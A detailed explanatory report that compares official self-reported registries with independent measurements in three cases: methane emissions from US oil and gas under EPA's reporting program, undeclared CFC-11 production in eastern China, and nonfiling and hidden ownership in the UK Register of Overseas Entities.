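The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires large sources of greenhouse gases to report their emissions to EPA every year. The general threshold is 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026). Carbon dioxide equivalent expresses other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. About 8,200 large emitters have to report, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. Fuel suppliers also report the emissions caused when customers burn their products.

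EPA has said that the programme covers 85% to 90% of US greenhouse gas emissions when suppliers are included. Most of that is carbon dioxide from burning fuel, which is easy to work out from the amount of fuel sold. The high percentage is therefore weak evidence that the programme captures methane leaks.

An oil and gas operator calculates its methane and carbon dioxide emissions for each type of equipment, such as valves, gas-driven controllers, storage tanks and flares. For wells, the rules treat everything that one company operates in a single geological basin as one facility. In 2021, when the programme counted a tonne of methane as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the reporting threshold was equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of methane a year, or about 114 kg an hour. Almost no single well site emits that much, so a threshold applied site by site would exempt nearly all of them. Because the threshold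 applies to a company's total emissions in a basin, whether a small well must be reported can depend on how much its owner's other operations there emit.

EPA also publishes a national greenhouse gas inventory, which is easy to confuse with the reporting programme. The inventory is based partly on the facility reports and adds estimates for sources that do not report. Researchers usually compare their measurements with the inventory because it is supposed to cover all sources.

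### The unfinished repeal

In September 2025 EPA proposed permanently ending reporting for 46 source categories, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Local gas distributors would leave the programme. Other oil and gas operators would formally stay in it, but the proposal would suspend their reporting until 2034, according to EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*.

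EPA has so far only postponed the reporting deadline. In February 2026 it moved the deadline for 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October and left the rest of its proposal for later, expecting to finish the repeal by October. Instead, on 13 October, EPA (2026) announced another extension, to 10 March 2027. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* gives the agency's two reasons: it needed more time to consider over 50,000 comments, and its electronic reporting system was not ready.

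On 22 October, two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the Environmental Integrity Project, sued over the second delay. EPA's administrator had reportedly indicated that month that the agency had not settled the preliminary scope of a final rule. The duty to report therefore remained in force in late October 2026. Reports for 2026 were still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after those for 2025.

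An operator that has not filed its 2025 report by the end of 2026 does not count as a nonfiler, because the deadline has moved. If EPA adopts the suspension, the same operator could lawfully file nothing until 2034, even if its wells leaked as much as before.

In May 2024 EPA revised its oil and gas rules to address gaps in reported emissions. Most of the changes first apply to reports for 2025, so the delay also holds up a test of whether they improve reporting. Congress has separately blocked a charge on the methane these operators report, which removed one motive for understating it.

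### A million measurements from the air

*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combines the results of 15 aerial survey campaigns over six regions that account for 52% of US onshore oil production and 29% of gas production. The flights took place between 2017 and 2021, according to the science magazine Eos.

Aerial surveys detect methane by its absorption of infrared light at particular wavelengths. Some instruments measure sunlight reflected from the ground, while others shine a laser down and measure the light that returns. With both types, a drop in light at those wavelengths indicates extra methane between the aircraft and the ground.

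Analysts need to know the wind speed to turn an image of a plume into an emission rate. If a plume contains 10 kg of methane and is 300 metres long, a wind of 3 metres a second carries gas that distance in 100 seconds, so the source must be emitting 10 kg every 100 seconds, or 360 kg an hour. If the wind is really 20% faster than the analysts think, the emission rate is also 20% higher than they calculate.

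An aircraft passes over a site in seconds. It may miss a site that leaks one day in ten, or measure it on a day when it is leaking. These errors roughly cancel out over many thousands of sites, so a regional total can be accurate even when a single site's measurement is a poor guide to its emissions over a year.

Small leaks are a bigger problem because the aircraft cannot detect them. Sherwin and colleagues estimated these leaks with simulations based on measured emissions. The estimates can greatly affect the total. In a hypothetical region with 1,000 sites, an aircraft finds plumes at ten, averaging 200 kg an hour each, for a total of 2,000 kg an hour. The simulation gives the other 990 sites an average of 2 kg an hour, which brings the total to 3,980 kg an hour. If their true average is 3 kg an hour, the total is actually 4,970 kg an hour, but the aircraft data could not reveal the error.

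In the six regions, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the gas produced escaped into the air, compared with about 1% in EPA's figures. In the Los Angeles Times' *US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks, study finds* (2024), Sherwin cautions that 3% is an average for the regions surveyed, not a national figure. The regions are weighted towards oil, and producers who are mainly after oil have less reason to keep gas from escaping. Losses also varied widely between regions. The lowest was 0.75% (95% confidence interval 0.65% to 0.84%), below EPA's 1%.

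The aircraft flew in daylight, and emissions could be lower at night. If crews vent gas mainly during working hours, multiplying a daytime rate by all the hours in a year overstates the total. This seems unlikely to explain a factor of three, since emissions would have to stop at night and also average a third below the measured rate during the day.

A survey of this kind has a large advantage over most top-down estimates because it can link a visible plume to a specific site. In principle, an inspector could compare the plume with the responsible company's report. But the researchers used anonymised measurements, so their published totals cannot show which companies' reports were wrong.

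### Counting from the ground

Williams, Omara and colleagues (2025), in *Small emission sources in aggregate disproportionately account for a large majority of total methane emissions*, started with the small leaks that aircraft miss. They collected 1,901 measurements from 16 earlier studies, most of them made from vehicles near the sites. These methods can detect leaks of about 0.1 kg an hour, while the most sensitive airborne system has a detection limit of 1 to 3 kg an hour.

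The researchers then applied the measurements to a list of about 674,000 active facilities in the continental United States. For most facilities, their model worked in three steps:

1. It drew at random whether the facility emitted more than 0.1 kg an hour, using the frequency in the measurements for that type of facility.
2. If so, it drew whether the facility was among the worst 5% of emitters of its type.
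3. It drew an emission rate from a distribution fitted to the measurements for that group. For the more productive wells, it drew a percentage of gas production instead and converted that into a rate.

They ran the model 500 times, each time also varying the original measurements within their margins of error. The estimate for 2021 is 14.6 million tonnes of methane, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.7 to 16.8 million. That is more than double EPA's inventory for the same parts of the industry and about 2.4% of gas production. The estimate excludes pipelines, abandoned wells, refineries and leaks beyond customers' meters, which other studies put at roughly 2 million tonnes.

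Satellite data support the general size of this total. Williams and colleagues compared it with seven other national estimates, most of them satellite-based, and it overlapped with six. Most of Williams's team work for EDF or its satellite company, while Sherwin's funding came from a Stanford initiative that the fossil fuel industry supports, so it is hard to attribute their shared conclusion to either group's interests.

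The confidence interval is probably too narrow. The model relies on only 20 measurements of gas processing plants and applies measurements from some basins to the whole country. In the Appalachian basin, which has many old wells that produce little, its estimate is more than double the satellite estimates. The satellite estimates may be the wrong ones, since they are based on relatively few observations there. Still, these wells are the most likely to belong to exempt operators, so an error here would matter more than the same error elsewhere.

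### Dividing the missing methane

The facility reports may fall short of measured emissions because some operators are below the reporting threshold, others should have reported and did not, or those that reported gave figures that were too low. No study appears to separate these causes, but the published numbers put some rough limits on them.

Williams and colleagues attribute 44% of all the methane, or about 6.4 million tonnes, to low-producing sites, which they define as those producing less than 15 barrels of oil equivalent a day from oil and gas combined. A company may still have to report on these sites, because the reporting threshold depends on its emissions across a basin. The average low-producing site emits 1.3 kg of methane an hour, or about 11 tonnes a year. Counting only methane, a company with 88 average sites in one basin would reach the threshold and have to report on all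 of them.

The table shows how much depends on who owns these wells. It assumes that every other site belongs to a company required to report, and that the facility reports add up to 7.3 million tonnes, half of the measured total. That figure overstates the reported emissions, since even EPA's whole inventory, which includes estimates for sources that do not report, is smaller.

| Share of low-producing sites' methane that is exempt | Exempt methane | Left for nonfiling and underreporting |
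|---|---|---|
| All | 6.4 million t | 0.9 million t |
| Half | 3.2 million t | 4.1 million t |
| A quarter | 1.6 million t | 5.7 million t |

On these assumptions, exemptions explain most of the missing methane only if exempt companies emit more than 57% of the methane from low-producing sites. If the reports add up to only 4 million tonnes, that threshold rises to 83%. These conditions are fairly demanding, but neither study rules them out. If the true total is 12.7 million tonnes, the bottom of the confidence interval, the wells in the table's top row could account for the entire shortfall.

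Nonfiling probably explains only a small part of the gap between reported and measured emissions. A company just over the threshold emits about 1,000 tonnes of methane a year, so a thousand such companies would have to not file to leave out a million tonnes. That is a lot for a programme with about 8,200 emitters across all industries. A few very large companies could leave out as much, but they would be hard to overlook. Williams and colleagues got the locations and output of producing wells from a commercial database, and EPA could do the same.

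EPA could also check the operators in such a database against the reports it receives. An operator's absence from the reports would prove little, because operators calculate the emissions that determine whether they must report. The Toxics Release Inventory had the same problem with factories' use of solvents.

The remaining possibility is that reports are too low, which is likely given how operators calculate emissions. For much of their equipment, they multiply the number of items by a standard rate, which may not account for a valve stuck open or a hatch left open by mistake.

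A company can underreport methane from flares, for example, which burn off unwanted gas, if it assumes they work better than they do. Williams and colleagues use national averages in which 4.1% of flares are unlit and the rest destroy 95.2% of their methane. If all flares receive the same amount of gas, 8.7% of the methane escapes. A company that assumed every flare was lit and destroyed 98% would report 2%, less than a quarter of the true amount. Flares account for only about 4% of the measured total, so they cannot explain the discrepancy by themselves, but the same kind of error can affect other equipment.

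Such a report counts as misreporting in the sense that its figure is false, even if the company followed every instruction. An inspector would have to measure the emissions to find the error, because the form would match the company's records.

Formulas that underestimate methane make companies' reports too low, and they can also change who is exempt, because companies use the rule's own methods to work out whether they have reached the threshold. If the formulas capture half of the methane, a company needs 176 average low-producing sites to reach the threshold instead of 88, so a company with 120 such sites would lawfully stay out of the programme.

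The comparison with EPA's inventory is the best evidence that mismeasurement explains most of the gap. The inventory includes estimates for operators that do not report, so neither exemptions nor nonfiling can easily explain why it is less than half of the measured total. Unless EPA has overlooked a huge number of wells, its emission rates must be too low. Xia and colleagues (2024), whose study Williams and colleagues discuss, found significantly more sources emitting 1 to 10 kg an hour than EPA assumes.

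In the national inventory, known sites with wrong figures clearly account for more of the gap between reported and measured emissions than unknown sites do. The same is probably true of the facility reports, but proving it would require grouping the wells by owner and basin, measuring a sample from each group, and comparing the results with the owners' filings.

### Half a million small wells

Small sites still deserve attention, whoever owns them. A gas processing plant emits on average about 110 times as much methane as a low-producing well site, but there are about 590 such sites for every plant. Together, the 542,000 low-producing sites emit more than five times as much as all the processing plants.

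Low-producing sites make up about 80% of the facilities in Williams and colleagues' model. On average, each emits about a fifth as much methane as one of the other sites, but together they account for 44% of the total. A registry that left out all of them would miss a large share of the emissions, even though each missing site emits little. In the American farm census, by contrast, the missing farms were small enough to have little effect on total sales.

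Williams and colleagues estimate that over 99% of facilities emit less than 100 kg of methane an hour, EPA's threshold for a "super-emitter", and that together these facilities produce 70% of the methane (95% confidence interval 61% to 81%). The remaining 30% comes from the super-emitters, fewer than 1% of facilities, which some earlier researchers emphasized more. An inspector with time for only a few visits should go to the super-emitters, but fixing all of them would still leave most of the emissions.

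The 70% comes from a model, but aerial surveys give similar results. Flights with MethaneAIR, an instrument that measures both large plumes and diffuse methane over a region, put the share of emissions from sources below 200 kg an hour at 71% in the Permian basin and 88% in the Uinta basin. The model gives 77% and 92%. EDF researchers were involved in both the model and the flights, so the check is not fully independent, but the flights did not rely on the ground measurements.

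Most of these small sources may well belong to companies that already report, since a large company's leaking wells are also small sources and the threshold does not exempt them. The 70% figure is therefore a good reason not to look only for big plumes, but it is much weaker evidence that the reporting threshold is to blame.

EPA could still lower the threshold. Washington State recently did this for electric power companies, which from 2027 must report any emissions instead of only those above 10,000 tonnes. For oil and gas wells, a lower threshold would require thousands of small operators to report and give inspectors their names. But if the new filers used the old formulas, much of their methane would still be missing from the total, even though it would legally count as reported. Properly measuring a random sample of small wells every few years would do more to correct the national figure,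 with much less paperwork for the owners.

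## CFC-11 from undeclared plants in eastern China

CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to blow insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. By 2010 the world's governments were declaring almost no production of it, but it was still being made in plants that had never declared anything, whereas most of the methane missing from American reports probably escapes from sites that regulators could locate. Scientists noticed the undeclared production because the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than it should have.

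### Zero on paper

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals. Each government reports its national production of these chemicals every year to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, part of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Industrialised countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and developing countries by 2010, as Yang recounts in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (2024). Reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006.

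A government can only report the production it knows about. China, the largest producer of ozone-depleting substances, requires companies to hold a quota licence and register their production, sales and use. Yang puts the number of known producers at around 50, and officials inspect them often. A workshop that makes CFC-11 in secret is a nonfiler domestically. At the treaty level, its output counts as misreporting because China's national figure omits it, even if the officials who filed the figure believed it was correct.

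### A slower decline

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports air measurements from remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 part per trillion a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

A simple budget converts those figures into an emissions estimate. Around 2016 the air held roughly 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11. The gas has a lifetime of about 57.5 years, so natural processes should have destroyed about 90,000 tonnes a year. A fall of one part per trillion is only about 23,000 tonnes, so emissions must have replaced the other 67,000. The researchers' fuller models also gave 67,000 tonnes a year (give or take 3,000) for 2014 to 2016. That was 13,000 tonnes a year (give or take 5,000) more than the 54,000 for 2002 to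 2012.

An error in the lifetime would hardly affect that increase, because it would change the estimates for both periods by nearly the same amount. If the lifetime were 52 years, estimated emissions would be about 10,000 tonnes a year higher in both.

Changes in the winds were a more serious problem, because CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere and a shift in air circulation there could slow its decline without any new emissions. But the concentration gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, and simulations with constant emissions did not reproduce this. CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii had not risen and fallen with other industrial gases before 2013, but now did so in autumn, when air arrives from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that emissions had risen, though the circulation might have inflated their estimate of the increase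 by as much as half.

CFC-11 can be emitted without new production, because old foam and equipment leak it for decades. This store, which researchers call the *bank*, still held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. Without new production, the share of the bank escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years to explain the measurements. Demolishing old buildings can release the gas, but Montzka and colleagues expected such releases to increase slowly, starting in the rich countries that used most CFC-11 in the 1970s. US emissions had instead fallen between 2008 and 2014. The researchers therefore thought unreported production was the likelier source.

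### Two stations downwind

Measurements in Hawaii cannot show which part of Asia the CFC-11 came from because the islands are too far away. Matt Rigby, an atmospheric chemist, told Eos that "the further you get from the source, the more diffuse the signal becomes." Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*.

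They used *atmospheric inversion*, which works backwards from concentrations to emissions. Weather models simulate how pollution travels to a station, as members of the team explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Suppose there are only two regions, A and B, and the weather model gives these results:

| | Added by each 1,000 t a year from A | Added by each 1,000 t a year from B | Station reads above background |
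|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 ppt | 0.1 ppt | 5.4 ppt |
| Tuesday | 0.1 ppt | 0.4 ppt | 2.6 ppt |

The only emission rates that fit both days are 10,000 tonnes a year from A and 4,000 from B. A real inversion uses many readings and a map of many small squares, and the readings rarely determine the emission rate in every square. Analysts therefore start with a guess at the whole map and use the readings to correct it. If air from a region never reaches the station, the region's column in the table contains only zeros, and any emission rate for it fits the readings equally well.

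The inversion indicated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), an assessment for the treaty's scientific panel, puts the uncertainty in this figure at 4,000 tonnes either way and eastern China's share of the global increase at 60%, plus or minus 40 percentage points. UNEP says nobody could determine the source of the rest because the stations did not cover enough of the world.

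### Behind a seafood workshop

Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had meanwhile found 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces using CFC-11 to make foam, according to EIA's *China’s first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. EIA suspected that the companies used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Stricter building standards and the phase-out of a replacement chemical had made legal foam-blowing agents more expensive.

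At a treaty meeting in July 2018 China's delegation called the group's report baseless. That same month Chinese authorities demolished two illegal plants, and they found a third the following May. China described all three in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019):

| Site | Where it was hidden | Carbon tetrachloride found | CFC-11 found |
|---|---|---|---|
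| Dandong, Liaoning | Behind a seafood processing workshop | 145 t | None reported |
| Mengzhou, Henan | In an idle plant of a machining firm | 32.6 t | 29.9 t |
| Bo'ai, Henan | In an idle workshop of a resin maker | 70 t | 13 t |

Carbon tetrachloride is the main raw material for CFC-11. Even if the three sites had converted all of their stock, together they would have held only about 260 tonnes of CFC-11, less than 4% of eastern China's extra annual emissions of the gas. This comparison may understate what the plants produced, because a raid shows only what is in a building on one day, and a busy workshop might go through that amount many times a year.

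The missing production was also larger than the missing emissions, because most of the gas stays in the foam at first. Clare Perry of EIA told Cooling Post, a refrigeration trade site, that the treaty's technical experts had estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, far more than the three plants could have made. Those experts thought small plants would each make 100 to 2,000 tonnes a year, and large ones 50,000 or more. The estimated total could therefore have come from 20 to 700 small plants, or from one or two large ones. The three raids left most of this production unexplained, so Yang is generous in taking the plants' small size as a sign that there was no widespread return to CFC production.

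Inspectors and campaigners also disagreed about how many foam makers used the gas. According to EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, more than 85% of the companies that EIA surveyed confirmed using it. Chinese officials visited 1,172 enterprises between August and October 2018 and found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten, China Daily reported. They eventually fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan. Neither rate is a good estimate for the industry. EIA found its companies by following leads rather than by random sampling. The officials tested products at only 394 of the enterprises, and they began a month after EIA had published its accusations, which gave users time to remove their stocks.

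### Back to the old level

In 2019 global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes, to about their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014 to 2017. This sudden fall is further evidence of new production, since old foam in thousands of buildings would not stop leaking within a year.

Chipperfield and colleagues also report that emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to about 10,000 in 2014–2017, then fell back. Old foam cannot easily explain the rise, because making CFC-11 uses up the carbon tetrachloride. But the gas has other industrial sources, and its global emissions are not closely correlated with those of CFC-11.

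Yang credits China's crackdown with the fall, and the timing mostly fits. But eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which plants often make alongside CFC-11, had dropped suddenly in about 2016, and its carbon tetrachloride emissions began to fall in about 2017. Some producers may have stopped before the scandal became public, leaving foam makers to use up their stocks.

A return to the old level also does not prove that production has ended. Emissions stayed flat from 2002 to 2012, when scientists expected them to fall as the bank emptied. If a secret producer was running steadily throughout those years, its emissions would be part of the old level. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that emissions in 2019 were still between 1,000 and 50,000 tonnes above what the pre-2010 bank should have released. Their estimate of the total excess from 2012 to 2019 also depends on the baseline. It is 120,000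 tonnes measured against the earlier trend and 440,000 tonnes measured against the expected leakage from old products. Even an excess of 440,000 tonnes would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by only about three years.

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress*, argue that old products explain more of the rise than others thought. Their model uses a survival curve to vary the lifespans of foam products of the same type. For typical building boards, about 5% have gone by age 30, 25% by age 40 and 65% by age 50. On those assumptions, boards from the 1970s would have come out of buildings in large numbers in the 2010s. The researchers also point to several developed regions with unexpectedly high emissions and no sign of illegal production.

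This could well explain part of the increase that nobody has traced. It is a poor explanation for eastern China, where emissions rose and fell within a few years and environment officials found hidden plants equipped to make the gas. Liu and colleagues include an extreme scenario with no unreported production, but their middle scenario assumes 25,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2018.

### Following the raw material

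More inspections of the 50 or so declared producers would not have revealed the plants in Dandong, Mengzhou and Bo'ai. Cross-checking lists of chemical firms would probably have missed at least the first two, whose host businesses were in seafood and machining. Officials could have tested foam ingredients, but they did not expect anyone to go back to CFC-11 and had no procedures or equipment for detecting it.

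Audits of declared plants that make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, might have exposed the illegal production. China has 16 companies that produce the chemical as a by-product, and in June 2019 the environment ministry began sending teams to all of them to check daily how much they made and where it went. Each tonne of CFC-11 requires at least 1.12 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, so illegal production of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year would have used at least 45,000 to 78,000 tonnes. A careful audit of the 16 companies should detect that much if the illegal plants bought from them, but China's report does not identify the plants' suppliers.

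### Where no station is near

Outside measurement worked for CFC-11 partly because the gas lasts for decades. It spreads around the planet before it breaks down, so a few remote stations can track the total without anyone's permission. The rise began in 2013, but scientists did not announce it until 2018. The stations in Korea and Japan could narrow the source only to a few provinces, whereas aircraft can link a methane plume to a single well site. Investigators had to find the addresses on the ground.

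In much of the world, measurements could not have located the source even that precisely. Yang notes that few stations cover Africa, South America and the rest of Asia, and that illegal producers can move to places with less monitoring. China planned to start building its own stations in 2021. In 2024 the treaty's members approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations elsewhere, but the money does not cover building them.

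## The UK Register of Overseas Entities: unregistered companies and hidden owners

A foreign company that owns a house in London is much easier to find than the hidden CFC-11 plants were. Those plants were on no official list, while public land records name the company as the owner. Since 2022, British law has also required such companies to tell a second register who is behind them, and anyone can compare the two sources to see which companies have failed to register. When researchers did this, in both 2023 and 2026, most of the properties whose owners the public could not identify belonged to companies that had registered.

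### Two lists of the same companies

Parliament created the Register of Overseas Entities in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. The government promised that the register would make anonymous foreign owners of UK property reveal who they were. Companies House, the agency that keeps Britain's company registers, opened it that August, and companies that already owned land had until 31 January 2023 to register. Each company must name its *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it. Broadly, this means anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who otherwise has significant influence or control over the company.

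The reference list comes from HM Land Registry, which records land ownership in England and Wales. It publishes a dataset of every title, or registered holding of land, with at least one overseas company among its owners. Few registries have such a good reference list. Buyers want to appear in the land records because the records prove their ownership, and almost every company in the dataset has a duty to register. By contrast, when EPA compared accident plans with the Toxics Release Inventory, only 4% of the unmatched factories were real nonfilers.

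The dataset omits some foreign companies. Before 1999 the Land Registry did not ask companies where they were incorporated, so it cannot identify all the foreign ones. Largely for that reason, the law exempts companies that acquired their land in England and Wales before then from registration. Clerical errors cause other omissions. *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026), a study by the British think tank Tax Policy Associates, found foreign companies in the Land Registry's separate list of UK companies, though probably no more than 100.

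The think tank also came across a £12 million house in Oxfordshire that a Panamanian company bought in 1992. The house appears in neither dataset, so a search that started from the land dataset would have missed it. The Panamanian company had registered with Companies House and named a British Virgin Islands company as its owner. According to BBC reporting on leaked documents, a former Russian deputy finance minister ultimately controls that second company.

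### From 5,500 names to about 4,000

Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023), in *Catch me if you can*, compared the two sources as they stood in August 2023. The sources had no company number in common, so the researchers matched companies by name, allowing for small differences in spelling. They found 5,500 owners in the land data with no counterpart at Companies House, and then estimated how many of these had an innocent explanation:

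| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched owners | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Exempt because they bought before 1999 | −300 | −300 |
| Had already sold their land | −800 | 0 |
| Had registered, but the matching missed them | −1,100 | −300 |
| Failed to register | 3,300 | 4,900 |

The 800 are companies that told Companies House they had sold all their land before the deadline. The low estimate assumes the Land Registry still listed all of them, and the high estimate assumes it listed none.

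To measure missed matches, the researchers took a random sample of 100 unmatched owners, leaving out the pre-1999 ones, and searched for each by hand. Thirteen had registered after all. At that rate there would be about 700 missed matches among the remaining 5,200 owners, with a 95% confidence interval of 400 to 1,100. (The high estimate uses 300, slightly below the interval, and the paper elsewhere rounds the low total to 3,400.)

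This hand check takes little effort and more studies should copy it, but it covers only one kind of error. If the software had wrongly linked an unregistered company to a registered one with the same name, checking a sample of unmatched owners would not have caught the mistake. Companies House also told the researchers that some companies had dissolved without disposing of their land. Nobody knew how many, so even the low estimate could be too high.

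Between 60% and 89% of the unmatched names were real nonfilers, a high rate for list matching. These nonfilers made up 12% to 17% of the overseas companies that owned land in England and Wales.

Nonfilers made up a smaller share of property holdings than of companies. The land data covered about 94,000 titles, which the researchers converted into 152,000 properties because one title can include many flats. About 15,000 properties had no match at Companies House. The researchers judged that 9,000 to 13,000 of these belonged to companies that had broken the law by not registering, and attributed the other 2,000 to 6,000 to bad matches and outdated records. Nonfilers therefore held 6% to 9% of the properties, or about half as many per company as registered companies held.

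Official figures from the time are similar. In September 2023, Companies House's *The Register of Overseas Entities* (2023) claimed a compliance rate of around 90%, with just over 29,000 companies registered. The rate may come from dividing 29,000 by an earlier government estimate, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, that 32,000 companies would have to register. Such a ratio soon stops measuring compliance, because new buyers keep joining the register. By March 2026 the register had 33,140 companies, which would give a compliance rate of 104%.

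### Registered, but the owner is still unknown

Advani and colleagues also asked whether the public could find out who benefits from each property. A property passed only if the register named at least one person with a real stake in it (or a listed company or public body) and nothing in the filing suggested that other owners were missing. About 109,000 of the 152,000 properties failed, or roughly 71%. Unregistered companies accounted for at most 13,000 of the failures.

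Trusts were the main reason for the rest, affecting 69,000 properties. In a trust, a trustee, often a professional firm, manages property for the benefit of other people. For 54,000 properties, the overseas company named a trustee as an owner. The company also had to tell Companies House who had set up the trust and who benefited, but by law Companies House did not publish those names.

For about 18,000 properties, the overseas company was itself the trustee and did not have to say whom it was acting for. The register showed the trustee company's own shareholders, who typically have no claim on the property. The researchers call this information "actively misleading", even though the companies had filed what the law required.

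Another 10,600 properties belonged to 2,300 companies that named no beneficial owner. This is lawful if nobody passes the 25% threshold or controls the company. For example, five sanctioned oligarchs who each held 20% of a company that owned London mansions could all stay off the register. Companies can also easily claim falsely to have no beneficial owner, because a regulated British professional has to verify the identities of the owners a company names but not a statement that it has none.

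The government objected to this way of judging the register because, in its view, the register exists to show who owns the overseas company, who may not be the person who benefits from the land. It also argued that trust details should stay private because most trusts are family arrangements and many are for children or vulnerable people. The researchers replied that hardly anyone cares who owns a Jersey trustee company for its own sake, and that children who own shares directly get no such automatic privacy. The researchers have the stronger argument about the register's purpose, since ministers promised, when they introduced it, that it would expose the owners of property.

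They nevertheless repeated the calculation on the government's terms, ignoring who owned the property as long as some government agency knew who owned the company. Information was still missing for 38% of companies and 31% of properties:

| Problem | Companies | Is it against the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Did not register | 3,300–4,900 | Yes |
| Named nobody with a financial stake | 4,100 | Only if there was someone to name |
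| Named a company with no apparent right to be listed as owner | 1,400 | Probably |
| Named a UK company, which need not report trusts | 900 | No |
| May have an unnamed partner | 330 | Not necessarily |

Nonfilers were thus a third or more of the companies with missing information by the government's standard, but held only about a tenth of the properties that failed the public's standard. The size of the coverage gap and the share due to nonfiling depend heavily on what the register is supposed to show. The 71% and 38% figures are not rates of lawbreaking. The researchers could not estimate how many companies had named the wrong person or falsely claimed to have no owner.

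### The count in January 2026

Tax Policy Associates repeated the comparison more than two years later and sorted the results into five groups:

| What the register shows | Share | Could it be lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| An owner whom the study counts as disclosed | 56% | Yes, if true |
| Only trustees | 21% | Disputed |
| No beneficial owner | 10% | Yes, if nobody passes the tests |
| Only a foreign company | 5% | Rarely |
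| No registration | 8% | Only if exempt or wrongly matched |

The study describes these figures as shares of companies, but it counts about 98,000 companies, roughly three times as many as are on the register. It evidently counts a company once for each of its entries in the land data. Profitable Plots, a Singapore company with more than 1,000 entries, accounts for about an eighth of all the unregistered entries. It never registered, probably because its directors went to prison for fraud.

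This makes the 8% hard to compare with the earlier study's 12% to 17% of companies. The closest earlier figure is the roughly 12% of titles (11,600) for which Advani and colleagues found no registered owner. The drop to 8% suggests that some companies registered late, although the two teams matched names differently.

Some of the 8% are certainly spelling mistakes and old names. The land data lists fourteen properties under Al Jameel Holding Ltd, which does not exist, but Al Jameel Holdings Ltd does. Barclays Wealth Trustees (Jersey) appears not to have registered, but it seems to have changed its name to Zedra without telling the Land Registry. Tax Policy Associates looked for minor variations in names and counted doubtful cases as unregistered to avoid arbitrary judgements. It did not adjust the total with a hand-checked sample, and its description of the method does not mention removing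 pre-1999 purchases, so 8% is probably somewhat too high.

The think tank believes that most companies claiming to have no beneficial owner are wrong, but pension funds and other widely held investors often have nobody to name. In one case, a Jersey company that bought £94 million of property in Mayfair named a Bermudan company in the Brookfield investment group as its owner. The Bermudan company should not have been on the register. Brookfield has many shareholders, so the correct answer was probably that there was no beneficial owner, which would have given the public less information than the incorrect filing did.

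The largest group of doubtful entries consists of those that name only trustees. Whether they are complete depends on whether the law treats the person who put the house into the trust as having significant influence over it. That person usually sends the trustee a non-binding "letter of wishes". Tax Policy Associates argues that trustees follow these letters in practice, so the writer has significant influence over the trust and belongs on the register. Trust companies reply that a client with one house among hundreds has no such influence over the trust company as a whole. The think tank points out that the law refers to the activities of the trust, not the trust company, and understands that the business department agrees.

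One reader of the study objected that trustees have to decide for themselves, and that some letters go unused for decades. The study and the reader may both be right about different trusts. Of the 201 professional trustees in the data, 181 had never appeared alongside what the study counts as a true owner. This pattern looks more like an industry sharing a convenient reading of the law than 181 separate deceptions, but if that reading is wrong, the filings are still incomplete.

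The filings in the 56% are not all accurate either. The study's software counts a UK company as a disclosed owner even if that company claims to have no owner itself. List matching can identify companies that have not registered, but it cannot verify that a named individual is the real owner. One Jersey trust company, for example, names two people who appear to be bank employees.

The think tank roughly values unregistered companies' property at £13 billion, or 3% of a total of about £450 billion. It values property with only trustees named at £80 billion and property with no owner named at £48 billion. These figures are uncertain because the study bases each group's value on sales from 2023 to 2025, when unregistered companies made very few purchases. Its headline figure of £190 billion for all the hidden groups is also higher than the £163 billion total of its own breakdown. But there is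 no sign that the unregistered companies own the most valuable property.

### Registration as the price of buying

The results look very different when Tax Policy Associates divides them by the year in which the company acquired the property:

| Bought | Not registered | No owner named | Only a foreign company | Only trustees | Owner disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 9% | 9% | 5% | 22% | 55% |
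| 2023 | 2% | 12% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 2024 | 2% | 11% | 6% | 12% | 69% |
| 2025 | 1% | 19% | 4% | 12% | 64% |

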